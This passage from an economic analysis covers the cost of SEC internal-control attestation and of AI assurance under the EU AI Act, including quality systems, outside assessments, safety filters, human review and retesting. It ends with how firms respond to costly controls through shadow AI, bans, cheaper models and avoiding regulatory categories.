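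Adverse opinions were still about six times as common at the restating companies as at the others (18 companies compared with three). But because restatements are rare, most adverse opinions don't precede one. If 27 of 1,000 covered companies restated, which was the 2014–2016 rate for accelerated filers, then on these figures about nine of the 27 would have had an adverse opinion, as would about 55 of the other 973. Only about one in seven adverse opinions would precede a restatement.

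Auditors' record on fraud is similar. In a 2017 study by Donelson, Ege and McInnis, which GAO also cites, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds, or 28 percent. Studies that start from known failures measure how well audits warn investors, but not how many frauds and errors audits prevent, because they leave out cases where a company repaired its controls in time.

Investors seem to value an auditor's approval. The SEC cites a 2009 study of companies that had disclosed weak controls and later received a clean opinion on them. Their cost of equity, the yearly return that investors require for holding the shares, fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of that opinion. On $100 million of shares, that is about $1.5 million a year. Because these companies had disclosed a problem and then fixed it, a company that never had one would probably gain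 less from a clean opinion.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In May 2026, the SEC proposed a much wider exemption than the one it had adopted in 2020. Only companies that had filed reports for at least 60 months and had a float of at least $2 billion in two consecutive years would need an attestation. All other companies would be non-accelerated filers, increasing that group from 51.9 percent of reporting companies to 80.7 percent. The accelerated category would disappear.

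About 60 percent of the companies that now need an attestation would no longer need one. They include 964 large accelerated filers, although banks in the group would still need an attestation under separate banking rules. The 1,146 companies that would remain large accelerated filers hold 93.5 percent of total public float.

The SEC argues that companies could invest the money they save, and it expects lower costs to encourage some companies to list or stay listed. It estimates that the whole proposal, which also shortens many disclosures, would save about $1.9 billion a year after subtracting only $73,920 in annual costs. The SEC discusses the risk of weaker controls at length but lacks the data to put a dollar value on many of the costs, so the $1.9 billion estimate does not include the cost of less reliable accounts.

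The SEC also gives several reasons to expect little damage. The newly exempt companies would be larger and more established than those now exempt, and more analysts, journalists and large investors follow them. Auditors would probably find fewer weaknesses at these companies because of their size and maturity. Most have had recent attestations, so any decline in their controls should be slow, and they could keep buying attestations if they found them worthwhile. The SEC also cites the professors' study of the 2020 exemption. But it acknowledges that attestations may be partly why these companies have good controls, and that much of the research dates from the first years of the rule.

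These arguments apply to larger companies, but the one based on cost is weaker for them. If a serious control failure would destroy 10 percent of the value of a company with a $1 billion float, the loss would be $100 million. At the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 a year, an attestation would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a failure by at least 0.21 percentage points.

A company with a float of $75 million would lose $7.5 million in a restatement, so a $210,000 attestation would have to cut the chance of one by 2.8 percentage points to cover its cost. That is more than the whole restatement rate for non-accelerated filers in 2014–2016, so the attestation is hard to justify on these grounds. But the professors' studies can't rule out an improvement of 0.21 points, and about that much would be enough for many of the companies that the SEC wants to exempt. Attestations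 probably cost larger companies more than $210,000, but even at $500,000 the chance would have to fall by only half a point.

### Replies to the proposal

The five-year wait would exempt some very large companies. Georgiev names GE Vernova, an energy company with a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, and GE HealthCare, with a float of $34 billion. General Electric spun off both less than five years ago, so neither has filed its own reports for 60 months. Both already get an auditor's opinion on their controls. Georgiev recommends at least letting current large accelerated filers keep their status. The SEC's reasoning does little to address this objection, since neither company is small, short of money or new to the demands of public reporting.

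Audit firms made a similar point through their trade group, the Center for Audit Quality. Its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) supported simpler rules but opposed a five-year exemption for new companies of any size. Audit firms would lose fees under the proposal, so their view should be discounted somewhat. In the Center's *ACC Comment Letter to the SEC* (2026), members of corporate audit committees also thought the proposal might extend exemptions too broadly. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which has complained that US public markets are stagnating, drew attention to the effect of exempting every new company at a time of record-sized listings.

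Americans for Financial Reform (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, objected to the $2 billion threshold. The SEC had calculated that adjusting the current $700 million threshold for inflation since 2005 would give $1.15 billion, and adjusting it for growth in the S&P 500 share index would give $3.85 billion. The SEC chose a number between the two without deriving it from either. The coalition also noted that executives can influence float, a problem revealed by the bunching at $75 million. The SEC warns that companies may begin to bunch just below $2 billion, which would enlarge the exempt group.

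Some of the coalition's evidence is weaker. To show that costs have fallen, it cites research that put the average extra cost of an attestation at about $350,000 by 2012 for companies worth less than $10 billion. That is more than the SEC's estimate of $210,000, though still small for a company worth $1 billion. The coalition also cites a 2006 report that only 8 to 15 percent of companies with ineffective controls would fully disclose them without an auditor. That report came out before small companies had to assess their own controls, and about two in five non-accelerated filers now report that theirs are ineffective.

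Georgiev and the coalition doubt that the SEC has the legal power to do this. Congress exempted companies that are neither accelerated nor large accelerated filers, and the coalition argues that the SEC cannot exempt most of the market by redefining those terms. In the SEC's favor, Congress tied the exemption to categories that the SEC defines, and the SEC used the same method in 2020. But the 2020 change affected far fewer companies, and Georgiev argues that a change this large raises a "major question", which under US case law requires clear permission from Congress.

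In another reply, NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, quotes the SEC's acknowledgment that investors would lose some information without the attestations. PRI, an international network of investors, argues that attestations matter most for the mid-sized companies that the proposal would exempt. But PRI relies on research into the existing exemption, so its conclusion assumes that the benefits would be similar at larger companies.

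NASBA (2026), which represents the state boards that license accountants, suggested cheaper substitutes for a yearly attestation at every company. A company's audit committee could certify that it had overseen management's assessment, and inspectors like those of the PCAOB could review the assessments of higher-risk exempt companies. The chance of a review would give managers a reason to look for weaknesses.

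The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November 2026. Its *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) lists staff meetings that continued well after the July comment deadline. Staff met with the biotechnology company Olema Oncology on October 28, with Jay Ritter, who studies why companies go public, on October 29, and with a working group on foreign companies on November 9.

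## What AI assurance costs, item by item

Firms don't have to disclose what they spend on testing, documenting and reviewing their AI systems, whereas public companies must disclose their audit fees. Measured costs are therefore rare, and most published figures are forecasts. The best-known forecasts concern the EU's AI Act, whose duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

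AI assurance has four kinds of cost. A firm pays once for work that covers all its AI systems, such as setting up a quality management system (written procedures for building and checking products). It also pays for each system's documentation and tests, for each use that a filter or a person checks, and for each change that requires new tests. The euro figures in the table come from, or are calculated from, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The filter figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

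| Kind of cost | What it pays for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Per firm | Quality management system and the staff to run it | €180,000–292,550 to set up, then €71,400 a year |
| Per system | Documentation, testing, human oversight | €29,277 a year |
| Per system | Assessment by an outside body | €16,800–23,000 |
| Per use | Automated safety filter | 23.7 percent more computing |
| Per use | Five minutes of human review | €2.67 |
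| Per change | Retesting after an update | Up to €23,000 if the update needs a new outside assessment |

### Seventeen percent of a €170,000 system

The European Commission hired Renda's team, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, to estimate what its planned AI rules would cost. No firm had complied with them yet, so the researchers had no actual costs to examine and instead broke five planned requirements into tasks, such as checking data and holding meetings. They took the time for each task from the German government's standard tables for paperwork costs, priced it at €32 an hour, and added purchases such as security testing.

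Assurance for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop comes to an estimated €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the development cost. The largest item is work on robustness and accuracy, at €10,733, about half of which pays for outside security testers. Human oversight costs €7,764, most of it for a tenth of a data scientist's time. Record-keeping, information for users and checks on training data make up the rest.

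The 17 percent applies to a firm that does none of this work yet. Renda and colleagues assumed that IT firms would already be doing up to half of it and that other sectors would gradually catch up, so they expected the average cost to fall to €18,629, or 11 percent, by 2025.

Other assumptions push the estimate down. Most of the experts at the researchers' workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the rate for the listed tasks would raise the total by 24 percent, to about €40,250. The researchers also left out legal advice, for which they found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. Forty hours at €500 would add €20,000.

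The 17 percent figure also compares a yearly cost with a one-time cost. A firm that used the system for five years and paid the full €29,277 each year would spend about €146,000, or 86 percent of the development cost. The true share is probably lower, because a firm wouldn't need to repeat every task each year, but it is well above 17 percent for any system that stays in use.

The €170,000 figure has a weak basis. It comes from the websites of companies that sell AI development, which price a custom system at $100,000 to $300,000. In *The AI Act*, a 2022 paper on small firms, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues object that these are prices charged to customers, who may be paying a yearly subscription, not the provider's cost of developing a product. Vendors' advertised prices for AI compliance and certification are no better as evidence unless the vendors explain what work the price covers.

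A system may also need an assessment by an outside body. Renda and colleagues estimate that this costs €23,000, with €18,200 for the assessor and €4,800 for 150 hours of the firm's own paperwork. If other rules already require an assessment of the product, the two assessments can share some work, and the AI part costs €16,800. Existing certificates for IT security products cost more, at €25,000 to €35,000 in France and about €40,000 in the Netherlands.

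Experts also told the researchers that the bodies assessing medical devices seldom test software directly, partly because they cannot test it exhaustively and fear liability for defects they miss. The €23,000 is thus a price for a service few assessors were offering. Many firms won't need it because, under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance.

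### Procedures, auditors and staff

The estimate for a quality management system started with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees that launches a single medical device. When the researchers showed his figures to their workshop, six of 11 respondents called them the most realistic estimate.

Writing the procedures would cost such a company €80,100 to €160,100, and an outside audit of them would cost up to €65,100. The company would also need an information security system, which would cost €62,550 including its own audit. With training and documentation, the total firm-wide set-up cost would be €180,000 to €292,550. Each product then adds €13,000 to €37,500 for its own documents and an outside review of them. To keep the system running, the company would pay €9,000 a year for audits and €62,400 for a full-time employee.

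A company that already has a quality system would pay €104,750 to €137,300 to adapt it, and probably already employs someone to run it.

These figures also give a rough idea of what certification to ISO/IEC 42001 might cost. This international standard for managing AI appeared in late 2023, after the study, and outside auditors can certify that a firm follows it. The closest equivalent in the study is the information security system, which costs €30,000 to set up and €32,550 to audit (21 days at €1,550 a day). Certification covers the firm's procedures, so the firm still has to test each AI system.

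Technical standards for the AI Act will create more work for firms. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a firm needs six to 12 months to implement one standard, and about 35 are planned. The European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 proposal to amend the Act that delays in standards and in setting up assessment bodies could raise compliance costs.

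### How €400,000 became a typical bill

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), published in July by the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-industry think tank, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. According to the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that would be about 40 percent of its profits.

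Both numbers came from Renda and colleagues, who disputed Mueller's use of them in a 2021 CEPS piece, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. Their main objection was that the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, which they had assumed were a tenth of the total, and that it applies in full only to firms that do none of the work already.

Their study's tables support this objection. If every AI system in the EU were high-risk and no firm already did any of the work, the cost for 2021 to 2025 would be €31.3 billion on the study's higher market forecast. With a tenth of systems covered, and allowing for work firms already do, the same forecast gives €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with outside assessments. CEPS also pointed out that Mueller had counted whole sectors as high-risk, while the Act covers particular uses. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students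 or decides who gets a place.

The €400,000 figure is more defensible than CEPS allowed. CEPS suggested that Mueller had simply added the top set-up cost of €330,000 to the yearly €71,400, but the study adds them too, and gives €401,450 as the most that a company with 100 employees, one product and no quality system would pay in its first year.

Mueller wrongly applied that figure to a typical firm that deploys AI. Only providers need a quality system, and most of the cost doesn't recur. In its second year, the same company would pay €71,400, about 7 percent of the €1 million profit that Mueller's percentages imply.

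According to Tech Monitor, the European Commission rejected the €400,000 claim. The Commission drew much lower figures from the same study. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* estimates that supplying a €170,000 high-risk system would add €6,000 to €7,000 in compliance costs, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

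The study's labor cost, after the discount for existing practice, is €6,985, so the Commission seems to have left out the extra staff, data and security testing that firms would have to buy. Haataja and Bryson also concluded, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, that the Commission omitted some of the study's costs and that Mueller overlooked this. Much of the dispute was therefore about which parts of the same forecast to count.

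Researchers and lobbyists still repeat the larger figures without their conditions. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) write that complying can cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17 percent to development costs, and conclude that firms have a strong incentive to look for ways around the Act. That incentive would be much weaker for a firm that already tests its systems and has a quality system. In March 2026, the €31 billion figure appeared again in the headline of an opinion piece by the head of an industry association, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

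### Later estimates for small firms

Pellegrino and colleagues modeled a provider with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and €23.2 million in revenue. They first applied the Commission study's method, which divides a firm's AI sales into €170,000 units and assigns the full compliance cost to each. The modeled firm sells about 136 units, so compliance would cost nearly €4 million and require about 71 full-time people, almost half its staff. This result is implausible because a firm doesn't have to rewrite its data procedures for every unit.

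They then tried two other methods.

| Method | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission study's method, based on AI sales | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
| Same method, based on research spending | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Software subscriptions and staff time | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from public support centers | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

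The €301,200 estimate is the most believable because it starts from what the firm would have to buy and do, but it is still a forecast for an imaginary company. It leaves out the cost of the risk management system that the Act requires, because the researchers wanted results comparable with the Commission study, which was done too early to include that cost. They call for further research testing their model against real firms.

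In the Commission study, too, smaller firms pay much more per employee. Renda and colleagues assumed that half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system is the same for every firm. Under that assumption, a company with 50 employees and no existing system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year, or about €4,300 to €6,400 per employee. One with 100 employees and no existing system would pay €264,400 to €401,450, or about €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. Small public companies carry a similarly heavy burden under Section 404. According to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), the amended AI Act lets firms with fewer than 750 employees use simpler documents and a quality system scaled to their size. The Commission study's estimates may therefore now be too high for these firms.

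Some figures on actual spending exist for an earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also requires firms to document how they handle data. Renda and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 51 percent of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance, and 18 percent had spent more. For AI, researchers are still asking firms what obstacles they face. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, for instance, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop.

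### Filters and human reviewers

Automated filters are among the cheapest controls to run. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes separate AI models that screen what users ask Claude and what it answers, mainly to block help with dangerous weapons. Running Claude with these filters took 23.7 percent more computing than running it alone. The filters also blocked some harmless requests, raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

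The company reduced both costs within about a year. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a small classifier checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The system used a fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier would need to check every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. But these filters look for a few kinds of serious misuse. A filter that catches wrong part numbers in an appliance retailer's repair advice would have to check each answer against a catalog, and its cost could be quite different.

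Human review costs far more per use than a filter. If a reply takes one cent of computing, a filter that adds 23.7 percent costs about a quarter of a cent. Five minutes of an employee's time at €32 an hour costs €2.67, more than a thousand times as much.

The Commission study largely misses this cost because it budgets for human oversight as a fixed yearly sum. A tenth of a data scientist's time is about 195 hours a year, enough for 2,340 five-minute reviews. That is more than enough for the sixty-person company in the hiring example, which would reject 388 of its 400 applicants. A retailer that reviewed 400,000 applications would need more than 33,000 hours, or 17 full-time reviewers, at a cost of about €1.07 million a year. A fixed sum suits a system that one person watches and can switch off, an arrangement Renda and colleagues also count as human oversight, but not a system where a person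 approves each decision.

The retailer's bill depends mostly on how many decisions it reviews and how long each review takes. At one minute per application, the bill would fall to about €213,000, though a reviewer with one minute may do little more than approve whatever the software suggests. Reviewing a random 2 percent of applications for five minutes each would cost about €21,000. The retailer would learn how often the tool goes wrong, but would correct few individual mistakes.

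Some respondents to the Commission's consultation argued that constant human involvement can cancel the savings from using AI, and that in some tasks people make the results less accurate when they overrule the system. A firm should therefore check whether its reviewers improve decisions before it pays for more of them.

### Retesting after a change

A system that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June because its provider has replaced the underlying model, possibly without the deployer asking for the change. The earlier test results then no longer fully describe the system in use. The cost of retesting depends on how often the provider replaces the model and how many of the old results still apply.

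If every major update required a new outside assessment at €23,000, four updates a year would cost €92,000, more than half of what the system cost to develop. An audited quality system costs €71,400 a year to maintain, about as much as three assessments, and lets a firm make changes under procedures the auditor has already approved. At the workshop, several industry experts preferred this route for products that change often. But the set-up cost makes it a poor choice for a small firm with one rarely updated product.

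Another cost raised in the consultation grows with each version of the system. If a rule requires a firm to be able to reproduce old results, the firm must keep every intermediate version, along with the data that trained it.

Firms can also make new tests necessary by retraining a tool they buy. The vendor's tests still apply if the hiring company uses a ranking tool as it is, but they no longer cover all the training data if the company retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions. Renda and colleagues expected that an assessor would then have to examine both companies' data, or that each company would need its own certificate. A small firm can therefore save money by leaving a tested product alone, even if a retrained one would work slightly better.

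Public companies face a similar cost when they replace their accounting software, but they usually decide when to do so.

### Outside evaluation of the largest models

Developing the most advanced AI models costs so much that assurance is a small share of the total. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) forecast that meeting the Act's requirements for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in building a model, including evaluations by outside experts. For a model that cost €100 million, that would be €70,000 to €1.34 million.

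The forecast assumes five employees working for three months, and it dates from 2023, when the law was still a draft. Thoroughly testing whether a current model can carry out cyberattacks, for example, might take far more specialist time. Even at ten times the higher rate, the cost would be 13.4 percent of the investment, below the 17 percent forecast for an ordinary high-risk system.

Delay may cost these developers more than the evaluators do. Renda and colleagues call delayed market entry a major cost but don't estimate it. If a new model would earn €10 million a month, a two-week wait for test results costs €5 million in sales, several times the highest estimate for a €100 million model. The developer may recover some of those sales later, but it still has a strong reason to want evaluations that are fast as well as cheap.

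### One system or twenty-five

A firm with one product pays €401,450 in the first year, of which €363,950 is for the firm as a whole and €37,500 is for the product. The table assumes that a firm with 25 systems pays the same firm-wide sum, and it includes the €29,277 cost per system of meeting the five requirements.

| First-year cost per system | 1 system | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the firm-wide €363,950 | €363,950 | €14,558 |
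| Documents and outside review | €37,500 | €37,500 |
| Five requirements | €29,277 | €29,277 |
| Total | €430,727 | €81,335 |

When a firm has 25 systems instead of one, the firm-wide cost per system falls by a factor of 25, but the total cost per system falls only by a factor of about five, because each system still needs its own documents and tests. Beyond 25 systems, the total per system hardly falls further. A firm with 100 systems would still pay about €70,400 for each.

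The table probably overstates the larger firm's advantage, because one full-time employee could hardly oversee 25 systems, and auditors would charge more to examine a more complex company. The per-system costs may also overlap slightly, since the documentation estimate includes some testing. Even so, a small provider with a single high-risk product faces a much higher cost per system than a competitor with many. The firm with 25 systems can also reduce its other costs if the systems are similar, for example by testing one model that several of them use.

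### When models get cheaper

The research group Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. A firm's costs for documentation, audits and human review depend mostly on wages, which don't fall that fast.

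Suppose a firm spends €50,000 a year on computing for an AI system and €29,277 on assurance. Assurance is 37 percent of the total. A year later, the same performance costs about €3,850 in computing. If nothing else changes, assurance is now 88 percent of the total, and the system with assurance costs 8.6 times as much as the same system without it, up from 1.6 times.

But the gap in euros is still €29,277. The price of the model doesn't appear in the break-even formula, so a firm following the formula would make the same choice in both years. A manager comparing two quotes might choose differently, because paying €33,000 for something available at €3,850 looks much worse than paying €79,000 instead of €50,000.

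Cheaper models can also make controls more worthwhile, because firms will use the models more. If the firm in this example handles 13 times as many tasks, its computing bill stays at €50,000 and the fixed cost of assurance per task falls by more than 90 percent, so the firm is more likely to be above its break-even scale. But if a person reviews every output, review costs 13 times as much, and the firm will be tempted to drop it.

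Automated checks are the exception, since most of their running cost is computing, and they should get cheaper as the models do. Firms are therefore likely to replace human reviewers with AI ones wherever rules allow it. That would keep per-use costs low, but someone has to test each AI reviewer and retest it whenever its model changes.

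## What firms do when controlled AI costs more

A firm that replaces its human reviewers with AI ones still pays for controls. Many firms use AI with almost no controls, often without deciding to, because an employee pasted some work into a free chatbot. A firm can also buy a cheaper model, argue that a rule doesn't cover what it is doing, keep a product out of a strict market, or give up on AI. Some buyers create pressure for controls by refusing to use AI that lacks them.

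### Staff who bring their own AI

"Shadow AI" means AI tools employees use for work without their employer's approval. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools their employer provided. Almost half admitted to breaking their organization's rules on AI.

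Employees at many companies use AI tools their employer hasn't bought. According to Fortune (2025), an MIT study found that 40 percent of companies had bought subscriptions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while employees at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for work. These percentages are rough because the study drew on interviews with 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

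Estimates of how many people use unapproved AI tools depend on the question asked. WICPA's *Survey* (2025), from an association of accountants, reports that 59 percent of US employees do. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports 49 percent among British and American staff, from a survey by BlackFog, which sells protection against data leaks. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* cites a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organizations, which found that up to a third used AI without oversight by the IT department.

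Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced that employee use of shadow AI had tripled to 45 percent, a widely quoted figure that is misleading. The underlying report, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), counts everyone who regularly uses AI on a company device, "authorized or not". It also found that 67 percent of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. If that share holds among the regular users, about 30 percent of employees regularly use AI outside their company's accounts, which is close to Lenovo's figure. This estimate leaves out AI use on personal laptops.

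Employees may use unapproved tools because a free chatbot costs them nothing, and if a customer list leaks, the employer bears most of the loss. In the break-even formula, d is close to zero for the employee even when it is large for the firm. The approved tool may also be worse for the job. The Journal of Accountancy reports a survey in which 52 percent of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 percent said the tools fully met their needs. TechIntelPro reports that 63 percent of respondents in BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option.

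Managers often know about shadow AI. In the Journal of Accountancy's survey, 57 percent of shadow AI users who had shared possibly sensitive information said their direct managers were aware of it. Senior leaders are also more willing to take the risk. WICPA reports that 93 percent of executives and senior managers use unapproved tools, and Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that top executives are nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favor speed over AI security controls. These leaders decide whether to pay for controls. A firm that buys no subscriptions and doesn't ask which tools employees use gets the benefit of AI without paying for it, so some shadow AI is probably an undocumented choice to save money.

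The lost controls are mostly records and access limits. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists common uses such as drafting documents, reviewing code, writing to customers and supporting operational decisions, and warns that personal accounts leave the organization less able to see or audit the work. If the recruiter in the hiring example pastes 400 applications into a personal chatbot account, the company has no bias test or log, and may not know that its hiring involves AI.

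Shadow AI played a part in 43 percent of security incidents at the 602 breached organizations in IBM's 2026 data breach study, and more than two-thirds of organizations had no process to limit it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that the share had been 20 percent the year before, and that breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average. The average for all breaches was about $5 million.

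The extra $390,000 in breach costs is a weak reason to buy approved tools. Suppose a firm with 600 employees could give each of them a controlled tool for $30 a month, or $216,000 a year in total. If the firm has a one-in-twenty chance of a breach each year, avoiding the extra cost is worth only $19,500 a year on average. The tool would have to justify the rest of its price by being useful or by making breaches less common. IBM's study can't show whether approved tools make breaches less common, because every organization in the sample had a breach. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weak security in general.

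### Whether bans stop it

The simplest way to avoid paying for controlled AI is to forbid AI. Samsung did so in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Gillespie and colleagues doubt that bans work. They found that 67 percent of employees whose organization had banned generative AI had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, compared with 56 percent of those with a policy guiding its use and 33 percent of those with no policy.

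These figures cover only employees who use AI, and a ban changes which employees do. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI when there is no policy, and a third of them, 20 people, upload company files. After a ban, 20 people still use AI and 67 percent of them, about 13, upload files. The ban has cut the number of people uploading files by about a third, but the rate among remaining users has doubled. Firms may also ban AI because they have already had a leak, as Samsung did.

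Some employees do obey restrictions on AI. In one survey, 27 percent of employees never used AI at work, and 14 percent of those non-users said that AI tools were not approved or allowed. That group is nearly 4 percent of all employees, and only about 6 percent reported a ban on generative AI.

Others hide their use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose companies banned generative AI, some of whom used it secretly. Three participants used it on their own laptops. One participant, who sometimes manages others, had "turned a blind eye" to it. These workers may be unusually willing to break a ban because they gain more than most from AI, which can spare them slow keyboard navigation.

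### Buying a cheaper model

In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (December 2026).

Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo costs 10 cents. Over 100 tasks, a firm that picks Ergo saves $90 but gets 20 more failures, so Ergo is the better buy if each failure costs less than $4.50. When software fails an automated test, sending it to the stronger model may cost only a few cents. A failure that reaches a customer, like a wrong part number from the appliance retailer, would cost $10 or more.

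This choice has nothing to do with controls. Anthropic's early safety filters added 23.7 percent to the cost of running its model, so removing them would have cut the bill by about 19 percent, while Ergo cuts it by 90 percent. Most of the price gap must come from something other than controls, such as a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

Price can also determine which model a firm chooses from the same provider. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave Meta's Muse Ember a score of 36 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task ("Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...", November 2026). A firm that moves from Wonder to Ember still deals with Meta, so it is unlikely to be switching to avoid Meta's oversight.

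Choosing an open-weight model removes some of the provider's controls. If a firm runs Ergo on its own computers, Amazon can't watch for misuse, block a request or cut off a customer. But a firm that adds its own filters, keeps its own logs and limits who has access still has controlled AI, whatever it paid for the model. It also decides when the model changes, so it avoids the retesting needed when a provider replaces a model without asking.

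Whether a firm can afford its own controls depends on how many tasks it runs. At 100,000 tasks a year, Ergo would save $90,000 in the example above, so a firm could spend $50,000 on testing and logging and still save $40,000. At 10,000 tasks it would save $9,000, which wouldn't pay for much testing or logging. Small firms are therefore more likely to end up choosing between an expensive model with the provider's oversight and a cheap one with very little oversight.

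There is little evidence that firms have moved to open-weight models in large numbers. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that open-weight models handled 13 percent of business AI work, down from 19 percent six months earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, and the survey came out long before the cheap models of late 2026. Market shares also can't show why a firm chose a model. To find out how much firms will pay for controls, a researcher would have to vary the price of the controls and keep the model the same.

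### Staying out of a legal category

Firms that face a legal duty can also arrange the work so that the duty doesn't apply. Yew and colleagues sort the ways of doing this under the EU AI Act into three groups. A firm could argue that its product falls outside the Act altogether, for example because a person stands between the software and the decision. It could claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Or it could accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. Their classification covers only conduct that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose and saves the firm money.

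Yew and colleagues write that there is little documentation so far of firms using these strategies in response to the Act, so their taxonomy of possibilities relies largely on precedents from other fields. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck, which faced easier US environmental rules than a passenger car. Yew and colleagues also note that courts have not yet interpreted the Act and might reject some of the strategies. Courts have already resisted some of the arguments under other laws. When users sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as scans of faces, Google argued that its conduct took place on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case.

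Firms can split a use into steps as well as rename it. A vendor might have an AI model score each part of a job application and then combine the scores with a fixed formula, so that the formula appears to produce the ranking. Firms can also try to influence which uses a law will cover before it passes. Yew and colleagues cite Workday, which sells recruiting software and proposed that AI rules apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision.

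The best evidence of how firms actually behave comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor and to notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and notices for 13.

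The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, has decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or is ignoring the law. Fewer than one in twenty employers posted an audit, which is hard to explain by lack of use alone, but the study can't show how many were avoiding the rule.

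Weak enforcement makes each of these choices less risky, and a firm that expects a regulator to miss most violations has little need for an elaborate legal argument. The New York State Comptroller (2025) audited the city's enforcement of the law and reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

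Whether avoiding a rule does harm depends on what the firm changes. If the hiring company has its recruiter read every application before looking at the ranking, it has added a control. But if the recruiter approves the ranking without checking it, applicants face the same risk as before with less protection. Yew and colleagues recommend that the EU clarify its definitions and consider requiring independent risk assessments, because a firm that assesses its own system can choose the risk category that suits it.

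### Keeping a product out of a market

A provider can also decline to sell where complying with the rules is expensive. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern was whether it could train on Europeans' posts under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Meta was also lobbying for looser rules at the time, so its stated motives deserve some caution.

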